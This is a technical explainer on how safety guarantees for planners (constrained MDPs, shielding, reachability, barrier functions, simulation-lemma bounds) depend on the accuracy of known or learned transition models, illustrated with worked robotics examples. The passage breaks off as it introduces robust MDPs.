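# Safety guarantees for planners with known transition models and with learned world models

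## Transition models, planners and what counts as a safety guarantee

A planner is a procedure that chooses actions by predicting what they will lead to. Robot arms, drones and computer players in video games can all use one. The planner proposes several sequences of actions, a model of the surroundings predicts the outcome of each, and the machine carries out the sequence with the best predicted outcome. Control engineers traditionally write the model themselves, using the laws of mechanics and measured constants. Many researchers now train neural networks to make the predictions, using recordings of what a machine did and what happened next.

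A safety guarantee for a planner is a proof that the machine it controls will meet an exactly stated safety condition, for example that a drone will never hit a wall, or will hit one on fewer than one flight in a thousand. The proof's main premise is a model of how the world responds to actions. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021), a review of the field, traces all such guarantees back to the assumptions and structure in the formal statement of the problem. A proof about a planner therefore holds for the model in the proof, and its conclusion carries over to the machine if that model is the true one or if someone has correctly bounded its error. A trained neural network used as the model does not come with either assurance.

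### Decisions, values and horizons

Researchers usually state planning problems as Markov decision processes, which have a set of states (for a drone, its position and velocity), a set of actions (the thrust of each rotor) and a distribution over starting states. A reward R(s, a) scores taking action a in state s, and a transition model P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of each next state s′. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Control engineers more often write the next state as a function f(s, a, w) of the state, the action and a random disturbance w. The two forms are equivalent. If the drone has only camera images, it must infer its state from these observations, and the process becomes partially observable.

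A policy π assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. Running it produces a trajectory, whose return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value J(π) is the average return over the trajectories the policy can produce. The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is called the effective horizon because it is roughly the number of steps ahead that matter. Dreamer, a family of agents from Google DeepMind that play games and control simulated robots, uses γ = 0.997, so its effective horizon is about 333 steps. A reward 333 steps away has 37% of the weight of an immediate one, and a reward 1,000 steps away has 5%.

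A world model is a transition model learned from data, written P̂ here. Each policy then has a value under P, which measures how well it actually performs, and a value under P̂, which is the only one the planner can compute. Theorists often measure the gap between P and P̂ by the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two assign to any set of next states. The maximum of this distance over all states and actions is written δ. Training does not provide a value for δ, because it lowers the average error on recorded transitions, whereas δ is a worst case that includes states and actions nobody recorded.

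### Two kinds of learned model

*Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes models that predict measured physical states, such as joint angles and velocities, from latent models, which mostly work from images.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) introduced PETS, an influential model of physical states built for simulated robots. They recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the state that followed. A network takes the state and action as input and outputs the mean and variance of a bell curve for each component of the next state. The training loss divides each squared error by the predicted variance and adds the logarithm of that variance, which penalizes both vague predictions and confident wrong ones. To predict further ahead, the program samples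 a next state from these bell curves and feeds it back in as input. On a simulated running robot, PETS matched one leading model-free method with an eighth of the data, and another with 1/125.

Images are harder to model because even a small colour frame of 224 by 224 pixels holds about 150,000 numbers, most of them irrelevant to the task. A latent world model therefore compresses each observation into a shorter description, the latent state, and predicts how that description changes.

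Dreamer's latent state has two parts, a memory h and a random code z (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025, *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*). A recurrent network updates the memory from the previous memory, the previous code and the last action. An encoder computes the code from the memory and the current image. A separate predictor produces a code from the memory alone, so the program can look ahead by using predicted codes when it has no more images to encode. Other networks predict the reward, whether the episode continues, and the image itself.

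Training adjusts the predictor to match the encoder and, with a tenth of the weight, adjusts the encoder to match the predictor. If this goes too far, the codes become trivial to predict and carry no information about the scene. Dreamer guards against this by stopping both adjustments once the mismatch is small, while still training the code to contain enough information to reconstruct the image.

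*DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses DINOv2, a pretrained general-purpose image network, as its encoder and keeps it fixed. DINOv2 turns each frame into a grid of feature vectors, one per image patch. A transformer predicts the next grid from the last few grids and the actions taken. It is trained to minimize the squared distance between predicted and actual features. Training requires neither pixel reconstruction nor rewards.

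How well planning works with such a model depends heavily on the amount of training data. In Push-T, a task in which a pusher must slide a T-shaped block to a target position, planning succeeded in 8% of trials when the model was trained on 200 recorded trajectories and in 92% when it was trained on 18,500. A model can be nearly useless for planning even when its predicted frames look close to right. On a standard measure of similarity between predicted and real frames, where 1 means identical, the model scored 0.949 with 200 trajectories and 0.987 with 18,500.

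The failure set, meaning the states the system must never enter, is also easier to specify when the model uses physical states. An engineer can write "altitude below zero", for example, whereas with a latent model someone must first work out which latent vectors correspond to a crash.

### Using the model to choose actions

A world model predicts the outcome of an action sequence and leaves open how to find a better one. Finding it is the planner's job, and Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, report that nearly all recent latent systems use one of a few hand-designed search rules. The cross-entropy method, or CEM, is the strongest in their comparison. In DINO-WM it works like this:

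1. The encoder turns the current image and an image of the goal into latent states.
2. The planner draws a population of action sequences from a bell curve.
3. The world model predicts the final latent state for each sequence, and the squared distance from there to the goal's latent state is the cost.
4. The planner keeps the sequences with the lowest cost and refits the mean and covariance of the bell curve to them.
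5. It draws a new population from the refitted curve and repeats, usually for a fixed number of rounds.

Model predictive control (MPC) repeats such a search as the machine acts. The machine executes only the first part of the plan, takes a new observation and plans again from there. Replanning helps because each observation replaces a prediction in which errors have built up. When Zhou and colleagues had CEM plan once and executed the whole plan without taking new observations, it succeeded in 74% of trials at steering through a door into another room. With replanning, it succeeded in 96%. Replanning also raised the success rate from 80% to 98% in a maze and from 86% to 90% in Push-T. Replanning can't prevent a collision in the first few steps, because the new plan comes too late.

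The cost in step 3 can misdirect the planner even when the world model predicts accurately. Sommer and Schilling prove that two latent models can make equally exact predictions but differ on which of two goals is closer, because stretching the latent space changes distances without changing the model's predictions. They also measured the effect in a world of two rooms, where a point just across the wall is close in a straight line but the path to it is long. With the same world model, CEM reached the goal in 13% of trials in the harder version of that task when the cost was latent distance, and in 73% when it was a learned estimate of the remaining steps.

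Dreamer uses its model earlier, before the machine acts at all. Training starts from latent states that the encoder has computed from past experience. A policy network, the actor, picks actions, and the world model predicts their consequences for 16 steps, producing what are called imagined trajectories. A second network, the critic, estimates the return from beyond the 16th step, and training adjusts the actor towards actions with higher predicted return. At run time the actor picks actions without lookahead. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, calls this *background planning*. The effective horizon is 333 steps but only 16 are imagined, so much of the estimated value comes from the critic, which has learned largely from the model's predictions.

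The third generation of Dreamer keeps interacting with the real environment while it learns, so its mistakes show up in new data, but Dreamer 4 trains without that interaction. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) train it in three phases. First, a world model learns from recorded videos and actions. The same network then learns to predict the recorded player's actions and rewards. Finally, the policy improves by reinforcement learning inside the world model alone, with a penalty that keeps it close to the imitated policy. The agent obtained diamonds in the game *Minecraft*, which takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, without having practised in the game. The motive for avoiding real interaction is partly safety, because a partly trained robot is dangerous, but it also means that no real outcome corrects the policy before it is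 first deployed.

Each of these methods searches extensively for plans that the model scores highly. In Sommer and Schilling's tests, CEM ran the world model 9,000 times for a single decision, then acted on the best results. Model exploitation means choosing a plan because the model wrongly predicts that it will do well, when in reality it does badly. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines this formally using pairs of policies that the true and learned models rank in opposite order.

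### Chance and ignorance

Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the world itself, such as gusts that push a drone by amounts nobody can predict, however many flights are on record. Epistemic uncertainty comes from too little data, and more data would reduce it. An example is uncertainty about how the same drone behaves very close to a wall if it has never flown there.

A network like the one in PETS outputs a variance that covers only randomness in the environment, such as gusts of wind. Chua and colleagues warn that this variance takes arbitrary values on out-of-distribution inputs (those unlike the training data), so the network may output a small variance for a badly wrong prediction. PETS therefore trains several networks and treats disagreement among them as a sign that they lack relevant training data.

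The distinction matters whenever a guarantee contains a probability. If a planner computes a 0.1% chance of a crash under P̂, that figure accounts for the gusts as P̂ represents them, but not for the possibility that P̂ is wrong. Including that possibility requires calibrated uncertainty estimates, meaning that events with a stated probability of 0.1% happen about one time in a thousand.

### Three strengths of guarantee

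Brunke and colleagues sort safety requirements into three levels. The strictest requires that the system never enter the failure set, whatever disturbance occurs. The middle level limits the probability of a violation. The weakest only encourages safety, by penalizing violations or limiting the expected total violation.

Probability bounds can apply to each time step or to a whole mission, and the two are easy to confuse. The formula in Brunke and colleagues applies to each step separately. If a robot is safe with probability 99.9% at every step, and the steps are independent, it gets through 1,000 steps safely only 37% of the time. Bounding the risk over a whole mission calls for a joint chance constraint, which *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) defines as requiring that the probability of entering the failure set at any point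 up to the final step be at most some small number ε.

An expected-cost guarantee limits the average of c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …, where c is a cost for unsafe states or actions. Wachi and colleagues count it among the most popular formulations, largely because this cost has the same form as the return, so an algorithm can add the two together with a weight. However, limiting the expected cost is different from limiting the probability of failure. Suppose every step in the failure set has a cost of 1 and there is no discounting. A policy that fails in 1% of episodes and then stays in the failure set for 50 steps has an expected cost of 0.5. A policy that enters the failure set for a single step in half of all episodes has the same expected cost, even though it is 50 times as likely to fail.

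The probability of ever entering the failure set is at most the expected number of steps spent there, so limiting that number to 0.01 also limits the probability to 1%. Discounting weakens this link because later failures count for less. With γ = 0.99, a crash at step 500 counts for less than 1% of a crash at the start, so a policy that always crashes late can satisfy a limit that looks strict.

Stronger safety guarantees require better models. According to *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), methods that treat safety as a soft constraint need no explicit model because the agent learns about danger by encountering it, while probabilistic guarantees require a probabilistic model or one built from samples. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends hard guarantees where a single violation would be catastrophic, as in a car crash,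 and lists accurate models among their requirements. Learned models are therefore least suited to tasks where a violation would do the most harm.

Safety guarantees for methods that don't learn a transition model can also depend on how well a model matches the real system. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) treat the transition model as unknown and estimate safety from trial runs. They prove that, with high probability, the violation of the safety constraint during training stays below a bound made up of the bias in the estimates and a sampling error that shrinks with more runs. They trained policies in simulation and transferred them, without further training, to a humanoid robot and a small drone. They acknowledge that some of the theorems' assumptions fail in this implementation. Because the trial runs took place in a simulator,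 any bound derived from them is for the simulator's transition model, and it applies to the physical robot or drone only to the extent that the simulator matches it.

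## Proofs that take the transition model as known

Several methods use a transition model to give safety guarantees. Constrained Markov decision processes keep the expected cost of unsafe behaviour below a limit. Shielding, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability and control barrier functions are meant to ensure that the system never enters the failure set, which is the strictest kind of guarantee. In their standard form, all four methods assume that the transition model is correct, and each proof uses this assumption at a specific step.

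### Constrained Markov decision processes

A constrained Markov decision process is a Markov decision process with one or more added costs and a limit on the expected total of each. The designer supplies the costs and limits along with the rest of the decision process, including its transition probabilities. The task is to find the policy with the highest expected return among those that stay within the limits.

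Without a limit on total expected cost, a planner can work backwards from the last step and pick the best action in each state. This procedure can fail when there is a limit, because whether the policy can take a costly action in one state depends on how much cost it incurs in others. The best policy may even have to choose between actions at random. Suppose a delivery robot can take a shortcut with an expected cost of 2 or a slower detour with no cost, and the limit is 1. The best policy takes the shortcut with probability one half, and no policy that always makes the same choice does as well within the limit.

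Altman showed in 1999 that linear programming solves such problems. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, set out the version for a fixed number of steps. The unknowns are the numbers qₕ(s, a), where qₕ(s, a) is the probability that the system is in state s and takes action a at step h. Together these numbers form the policy's occupancy measure. The expected return is the sum of qₕ(s, a)R(s, a) over all steps, states and actions, and the linear program maximizes it under four conditions:

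1. The expected total cost, which is the sum of qₕ(s, a)c(s, a), is at most the limit.
2. At the first step, the probabilities of the states match the starting distribution.
3. At every later step, Σₐ qₕ(s, a) = Σ P(s | s′, a′) qₕ₋₁(s′, a′), where the second sum runs over all previous states s′ and actions a′.
4. No qₕ(s, a) is negative.

Condition 3 uses the transition model to require that the probability of being in a state equal the probability flowing into it from the previous step. The occupancy measure of every policy satisfies conditions 2 to 4. Conversely, any set of numbers that satisfies them is the occupancy measure of some policy, the one that takes action a in state s with probability qₕ(s, a) / Σ_b qₕ(s, b). A search over q therefore covers all policies, including randomized ones. The solution stays within the cost limit, and no policy within that limit has a higher expected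 return.

The model has the same role in other versions of the method. *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives the discounted version, where the transition probabilities again appear in an equality constraint, now multiplied by the discount factor γ. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints* (2020) states the result for long-run averages under the explicit condition that the transition probabilities are known.

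If the designer uses a learned model P̂ in condition 3, the program still returns a policy, but condition 1 limits only that policy's cost under P̂.

### Ten steps beside a ledge

Much can depend on one number. Suppose a robot must take ten steps beside a ledge and, according to the model, has a 0.001 probability of slipping off at each step. The robot's designers accept at most a 1% probability of a fall over the whole route.

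We can write this as a constrained Markov decision process by adding a state called "fallen", which the robot can't leave, and assigning a cost of 1 to entering it. The robot can fall only once, so the expected cost equals the probability of a fall. Condition 3 multiplies the probability that the robot is still on the path by 0.999 at each step. The risk over ten steps is therefore 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or 0.9955%, and the route passes.

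Suppose the true slip rate is 0.003, perhaps because the floor is wet. The risk is then 1 − 0.997¹⁰, or about 3%, which is three times the limit. The calculation is still valid for the slip rate it assumed, but that rate is wrong for this floor. A much smaller error would also be enough, because the route exceeds the limit as soon as the slip rate rises above 0.0010045, about half a percent more than the assumed rate.

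Ruling out an error of this kind takes a lot of data. Suppose the designers estimated 0.001 from one slip in 1,000 recorded steps. If the true rate were 0.003, they would have about a 20% chance of seeing at most one slip in that many steps.

### Shielding

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) presents a method that needs no probabilities. It uses a shield, a safety filter that blocks any action after which the environment could force a violation. The shield is meant to keep a learning agent safe both while it explores and after training.

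The designer supplies a safety specification and an abstraction. The specification describes what must never happen, in a formal language that can also express rules about timing. The abstraction is a coarse, finite description of how the environment can respond to actions. It must allow every sequence of observations the real environment can produce, and it may allow others.

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate the method with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in when the inlet valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and after each switch the valve must keep its setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The abstraction consists of these flow ranges and does not include how often people use hot water.

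The algorithm combines the specification and the abstraction into a game between the controller, which picks actions, and an imaginary opponent, which picks any observation that the abstraction allows. It then computes the winning region, meaning the states from which the controller can avoid a violation forever. The usual procedure works by elimination:

1. Start with all states that do not themselves violate the specification.
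2. Remove each state in which the opponent has an observation that leaves the controller without any action leading to a remaining state.
3. Repeat step 2 until there is nothing left to remove.

The shield permits an action only if the action is certain to lead to a state in the winning region. For the tank, the game has 602 states. The shield does not let the valve open when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow at the maximum rate could add 6 litres if nobody draws water. When the level gets too low, the shield opens the valve until the tank holds at least 4 litres.

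The shield keeps the system safe because the system starts in the winning region and never leaves it. Every state in that region has at least one action that keeps the system there, and the shield permits only such actions. This proof does not depend on the learning algorithm, so a designer can attach the shield to any agent, either by giving the agent a list of permitted actions or by replacing any unsafe action the agent chooses.

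The model describes the moves expected of the opponent, and the proof covers only observations that the abstraction allows. In the game that Alshiekh and colleagues define, the controller wins whenever the environment departs from the abstraction. They prove that a violation can occur only after the environment has done something the abstraction ruled out. They also prove that the shield blocks no more than it has to, in that every blocked action could lead to a violation in some environment consistent with the abstraction and with everything observed so far.

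If the abstraction includes the possibility of slipping on the ledge, the opponent can choose a slip at the first step. The shield therefore blocks the route whether the slip rate is 0.003, 0.001 or one in a billion.

### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

A tank controller can treat the water level as a whole number of litres, but a drone's position and speed vary continuously. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability solves the corresponding game for continuous motion. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reviews the theory and its applications, including avoiding collisions between aircraft.

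The designer supplies the transition model f(s, a, w), the ranges of possible actions a and disturbances w (such as wind), and a margin d(s) that is zero or negative exactly when s is in the failure set. The margin could be, for example, the distance to the nearest obstacle.

The method computes a safety value function V. This is the smallest margin the system will have at any time during a chosen period if the controller acts as well as possible and the disturbance is as bad as possible. The idea is easiest to follow in discrete time, where f gives the next state. With no steps left, V₀(s) = d(s). With n steps left,

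Vₙ(s) = min{ d(s), maxₐ min_w Vₙ₋₁(f(s, a, w)) }.

If Vₙ(s) is positive, then the system is outside the failure set now, and some action leads to a state with positive Vₙ₋₁ under every disturbance in the range. The controller takes that action, and the same argument applies with one step fewer. The system therefore stays out of the failure set for all n steps. Each step of the proof relies on the assumption that the real next state is one of the model's states f(s, a, w).

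Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a cliff 50 metres away, so its margin d is 50 metres. In the model, the brakes slow the car by 6 metres per second every second. The car then needs 33 metres to stop, so V is about 17 metres and the state counts as safe. On a wet road where the brakes slow it by only 3 metres per second every second, the car needs 67 metres and goes over the cliff. With the correct braking rate, the computation would have given a negative V.

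For continuous motion, the recursion turns into a partial differential equation:

∂V/∂t + min{ 0, maxₐ min_w ∇V · f(s, a, w) } = 0,

where f now gives the rate of change of the state, ∇V is the gradient of V, and V equals d at the end of the period. The product ∇V · f is the rate at which V changes as the system moves, and it is where the model enters. The action that achieves the maximum is also the safest one available, so the same computation produces both a safe set and a controller that keeps the system inside it.

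In this game the disturbance, such as wind, may depend on the action taken at the same instant. Bansal and colleagues explain that this is because the guarantee has to cover whichever possible wind is worst for the chosen action, not because the wind reacts to the controller.

The main drawback of reachability analysis is the amount of computation. The standard software solves the equation on a grid. With 100 grid points per variable, a system with three state variables requires a million points, and one with six requires a trillion. Bansal and colleagues describe ways to split some systems into smaller parts that can be solved separately. Another approach is to train a neural network to approximate the safety value function V. Researchers now use this approach on learned latent states, where the transition model f is itself learned. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) contrasts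 safety filters built on learned models with classical reachability and barrier methods, which typically assume known dynamics.

### Control barrier functions

To use a control barrier function, the designer proposes a safe set, defined as the states where some function h(s) is at least zero, and checks a condition at each state separately instead of solving an equation over the whole state space. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) gives the theory for systems of the form ds/dt = f(s) + g(s)a, where the action a affects the motion linearly.

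The function h is a control barrier function if every state has an available action a that satisfies the barrier inequality

∇h(s) · (f(s) + g(s)a) ≥ −k h(s),

where k is a positive constant. Ames and colleagues allow a more general function of h on the right-hand side. The left-hand side is the rate of change of h, so the inequality limits how fast the system may approach the edge of the safe set, and the limit tightens as the system gets closer.

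The inequality keeps the safe set invariant, meaning that a system that starts inside never leaves. If dh/dt ≥ −kh at all times, then h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−kt). This bound stays positive when h(0) is positive, so h does too. At the edge of the set, where h = 0, the inequality becomes dh/dt ≥ 0, so h can't be decreasing there. Nagumo proved in the 1940s that this edge condition is necessary and sufficient for invariance, provided the gradient of h is not zero at the edge.

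Suppose a robot controls its velocity directly and must not cross a line on the floor. If h is its distance from the line in metres and k is 1 per second, the inequality allows the robot to approach at up to 2 metres per second from 2 metres away, and at up to 0.1 metres per second from 10 centimetres away. Earlier versions of the method required that h never decrease, which would forbid the robot from approaching the line at all. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) calls that condition too restrictive in the interior of the safe set.

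To use h as a safety filter, a program finds the action closest to the planner's proposal that satisfies the inequality. The calculation is quick because the inequality is linear in a. Finding a suitable h is harder. If the robot controls its acceleration instead of its velocity, h has to include the braking distance as well as the distance from the line, because a fast robot may be unable to stop in time. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability can supply such functions, as Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues (2026) note in *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*.

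The transition model enters the inequality through f and g on the left-hand side. Suppose the model omits a slope in the floor that makes the robot drift towards the line at 0.1 metres per second. When the filter computes a rate of −h, the true rate is −h − 0.1. A planner that keeps heading for the line can then bring the robot up to 10 centimetres beyond it. The larger set h ≥ −0.1 is still invariant. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives general conditions under which disturbances enlarge the invariant set in this way. The designer could compensate for the drift by moving the line, but only after finding out how large the drift can be.

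### How sensitive each guarantee is to model error

The four methods need different knowledge about the world, and so different mistakes invalidate them.

| Method | Knowledge required | Errors that leave the guarantee intact | Errors that can break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained Markov decision process | Probability of every transition | Errors that do not push the true expected cost above the limit | Underestimating the probability of costly transitions |
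| Shielding | Which transitions are possible | Any error about how likely the listed transitions are; listing impossible ones | Leaving out a possible transition |
| Hamilton-Jacobi reachability | Equations of motion and range of disturbances | Any error about which disturbances in the range are likely; too wide a range | Wrong equations, or a disturbance outside the range |
| Control barrier function | Equations of motion | Errors that still leave the true rate of change above the barrier limit | Larger errors near the edge of the safe set |

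A designer who is unsure about the environment can make a shield safer by adding transitions to the abstraction. This gives the opponent more moves, so the winning region may shrink, but it cannot gain any unsafe states. Widening the range of disturbances has the same effect in Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. Uncertainty about probabilities is harder to handle because they must add up to 1, so raising one means lowering another. On the ledge, a higher slip rate is clearly the cautious assumption. In a model with thousands of states, which changes are cautious depends on what happens after each transition, and therefore on the policy the planner is still looking for.

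This robustness can make shields very restrictive. If the ledge is the only way to the robot's destination, a shield that accounts for possible slips will keep the robot from reaching it. Constrained programming can allow a route with a small risk, but it relies on an estimate of that risk.

Learned models also make it difficult to say which transitions are possible. A network like the one in PETS outputs bell curves, which give some probability to every value, however extreme. A shield that treated all of these values as possible would block nearly everything. The designer has to ignore transitions below some probability, so the guarantee depends on whether the network predicts the probabilities of rare events correctly. The training data shows only that the recorded transitions are possible, and unrecorded ones may be possible too.

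### The case for proofs from a known model

The strongest argument for these proofs is that they cover every case the model allows. Bansal and colleagues point out that verification must account for all possible behaviours of a system, which most simulation-based approaches can't do. For example, a reachability proof for a drone covers every wind pattern within the stated range, including a gust at the worst possible moment, while a simulated flight tests only one pattern.

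Proofs also state their assumptions, so other people can check them. Hirsch and colleagues found that the canonical version of the theorem linking V to the safe set lacked a condition. In their counterexample, a system moves forwards at a constant speed towards a single forbidden point. The controller can push it sideways with any force up to a maximum, but the disturbance can only push fully left or fully right. The theorem as published classifies the starting state as unsafe, yet the controller can always avoid the point by waiting until the disturbance has pushed the system off its line and then pushing the same way. If the disturbance could also push with intermediate force, it could cancel the controller's push exactly and hold the system on course. The missing condition, convexity, requires that the disturbance be able to produce such intermediate motions.

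The mistake is harmless in that example, because it makes a safe state look unsafe. For a related theorem about reaching a target, Hirsch and colleagues give a counterexample in which the published result implies success from a state where the disturbance can prevent it. They do not think practitioners need to worry about either case. Ames and colleagues report that their own earlier work similarly omitted the requirement that the gradient of h not vanish on the edge of the safe set. Both groups could find the gap by comparing the steps of a proof with its assumptions.

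Engineers can build good models of some machines, such as cars and drones, from mechanics and a few measurements. Bansal and colleagues list applications of reachability in automatic aircraft landing, in-flight refuelling and the control of small drones. Ames and colleagues list uses of barrier functions in cars, drones, teams of robots and walking robots.

Good models are much harder to get when a machine has to deal with varied surroundings. Alshiekh and colleagues acknowledge that a faithful and sufficiently precise abstraction of a physical environment is difficult to obtain. Their shield makes this easier because it only requires a model of what matters for the safety specification. The tank's designers don't know how the heater's energy use depends on the water level, but the shield doesn't need that information. This approach works for a tank with one valve and a few measured flow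 rates. But a robot that clears tables in a stranger's kitchen may have to predict how a stack of plates will slide, and its designers have no equation for that.

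## Proofs that allow a bounded model error

Engineers rarely know a machine's transition model exactly, but they may know how far off their own model can be. Several families of theorems assume a limit on the error of each one-step prediction and derive a limit on what can go wrong over a whole plan.

### The simulation lemma

*Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) proved the best-known result of this kind, the simulation lemma, for problems with finitely many states. The lemma shows that if a learned model P̂ is close enough to the true model P, every policy has nearly the same value under both. Kearns and Singh assumed a bound on the error in each transition probability. Later authors restated the lemma using δ, the largest total variation distance between P and P̂ over all states and actions.

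The proof of the later version takes a few lines. Suppose that all rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the reward function is known. The value of any policy then lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). Let V(s) and V̂(s) be the policy's values from state s under the two models, and let P(s′ | s) and P̂(s′ | s) be the probabilities of moving to s′ when the policy picks the action. Each value equals the immediate reward plus γ times the average value of the next state. Subtracting one from the other cancels the reward and leaves

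V(s) − V̂(s) = γ Σ (P(s′ | s) − P̂(s′ | s)) V(s′) + γ Σ P̂(s′ | s) (V(s′) − V̂(s′)).

In the first sum, the two models disagree about where to put at most δ of the probability. Moving that much probability changes the average of V by at most δ/(1 − γ). The second sum is an average of the gap we want to limit, so it can't exceed the largest gap, D. Therefore D ≤ γδ/(1 − γ) + γD, and solving for D gives

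D ≤ γδ/(1 − γ)².

The effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) appears twice because a longer horizon includes more steps at which the model can be wrong and also increases the effect of each error. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 99. Values in this problem range from 0 to 100, so the bound rules out almost none of the possible errors in value.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found out why the bound is so loose. The proof above in effect lets another 1% of the probability go astray at every step, so that after 300 steps 300% of it would be in the wrong place. Lobel and Parr instead track the overlap, the share of probability that both models put on the same states. At least a fraction 1 − δ of the overlap survives each step, so after t steps it is at least (1 − δ)ᵗ. The average rewards at step t can then differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ᵗ. Multiplying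 by γᵗ and adding up over all steps gives

D ≤ γδ / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ(1 − δ))).

For γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the bound is about 50, half the old figure. Lobel and Parr also prove that no smaller bound can hold for all problems. Their two-state example can be restated with the robot beside the ledge. Suppose the robot earns 1 for every step on the path and nothing after a fall. The model predicts that it will never fall, but in reality it slips with probability 0.01 at each step. Its value is 100 under the model and 50.25 in reality, so the gap of 49.75 equals the bound.

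A planner can lose twice this much, because the model may overestimate the value of the chosen policy and underestimate that of the best one. In the example above, this guarantees that the chosen policy falls short of the best one by at most 99.5 points out of 100. To guarantee a shortfall of at most one point, δ would have to be about 0.00005. With Dreamer's discount factor of 0.997 and δ = 0.01, the tight bound on the error in a single policy's value is 256 on a scale of 0 to 333. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* uses the tight bound to calculate how long a horizon a given δ permits.

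The lemma also applies to costs. If a designer subtracts the bound from the cost limit and the planner meets this stricter limit under P̂, the true expected cost stays within the original limit. For a fixed number of steps, the overlap argument can give a tight bound. On the ten-step route in the previous section, the model's slip rate was 0.001 and the true rate was 0.003, so δ was 0.002. The predicted risk of 0.9955% could therefore be too low by at most 1 − 0.998¹⁰, or 1.98 percentage points. The true risk was 2.96%, just under the resulting upper bound of 2.98%, and designers who knew δ would have rejected the route.

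### Predictions a millimetre apart

Total variation distance does not measure how far a predicted outcome is from the actual one. Suppose a robot arm moves without noise, and the model predicts that the gripper will stop at 300 mm when it actually stops at 301 mm. The predicted and actual distributions have no outcome in common, so the distance between them is 1, the maximum. It would also be 1 if the prediction were wrong by several metres. When δ = 1 and γ = 0.99, even the tight form of the simulation lemma allows an error of 99 points out of 100.

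Noise lowers the total variation distance between two predictions. If both are bell curves with a standard deviation of 10 cm, a shift of 1 mm gives a distance of only about 0.004. A model of a shaky machine therefore has a much smaller distance than an equally accurate model of a precise machine.

Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, instead use the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. When each prediction is a single point, it is the distance between the two points, which is 1 mm for the gripper. They compare the measures on a system that randomly jumps left or right by a fixed amount, using a model that has the amount slightly wrong. The total variation distance is 1 however small the error in the amount, while the Wasserstein distance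 equals that error.

An error of 1 mm can grow over a longer plan, because the model makes its next prediction from the wrong place. The Lipschitz constant K limits this growth. If two states are a distance d apart, the same action takes them to states at most Kd apart. Let Δ be the largest error of a one-step prediction and eₙ the error after n steps. The existing error grows by a factor of at most K at each step, and the new prediction adds at most Δ. So eₙ ≤ Keₙ₋₁ + Δ, which gives

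eₙ ≤ Δ(1 + K + K² + … + Kⁿ⁻¹).

The result depends heavily on K. For a one-step error of 1 mm, the bounds are:

| K | After 20 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8.8 mm | 9.9 mm |
| 1.0 | 20 mm | 50 mm |
| 1.1 | 57 mm | 1.16 m |

With K = 0.9, the error never exceeds 10 mm, however long the plan is. A planner could allow for that by keeping the gripper an extra centimetre away from every obstacle. With K = 1.1, it would need an extra metre after 50 steps, and few workspaces have room for that. Asadi and colleagues describe a grid world in which K is 2. At that value, an error of 1 mm could grow to more than a metre after ten steps.

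These bounds also limit the error in a policy's value. If the reward changes by at most κ per unit of distance, Asadi and colleagues show that the value error is at most γκΔ/((1 − γ)(1 − γK)), provided γK is below 1. Suppose the gripper's reward changes by at most 0.01 per millimetre, γ is 0.99 and K is 0.9. A one-step error of 1 mm then changes the value by at most about 9 points out of 100, whereas the total variation bound was 99. With K = 1.1 there is no bound, because errors grow faster than the discount factor shrinks them.

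The theorem holds with K as the Lipschitz constant of the true system or of the learned model, whichever is smaller. Engineers can therefore restrict a neural network's K during training without knowing the true system's. However, a model with a small K can't be accurate where the real motion is abrupt. Suppose a model predicts one second ahead, and a robot slides a cup towards the edge of a table. From one starting position the cup stops just short of the edge. From another, 1 mm further on, it drops 75 cm to the floor. A model with K = 1.1 has to predict final positions at most 1.1 mm apart, so at least one of its predictions is wrong by about 37 cm, and the error bound Δ must be at least that large.

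### Planning for the worst model in a set

A planner can also take model error into account while it searches. In a robust Markov decision process, the designer replaces the single transition model with an uncertainty set 𝒫, which contains every model that might be the true one. The planner then looks for the policy with the highest value under the worst model in the set:

max over π of min over P in 𝒫 of J(π, P).

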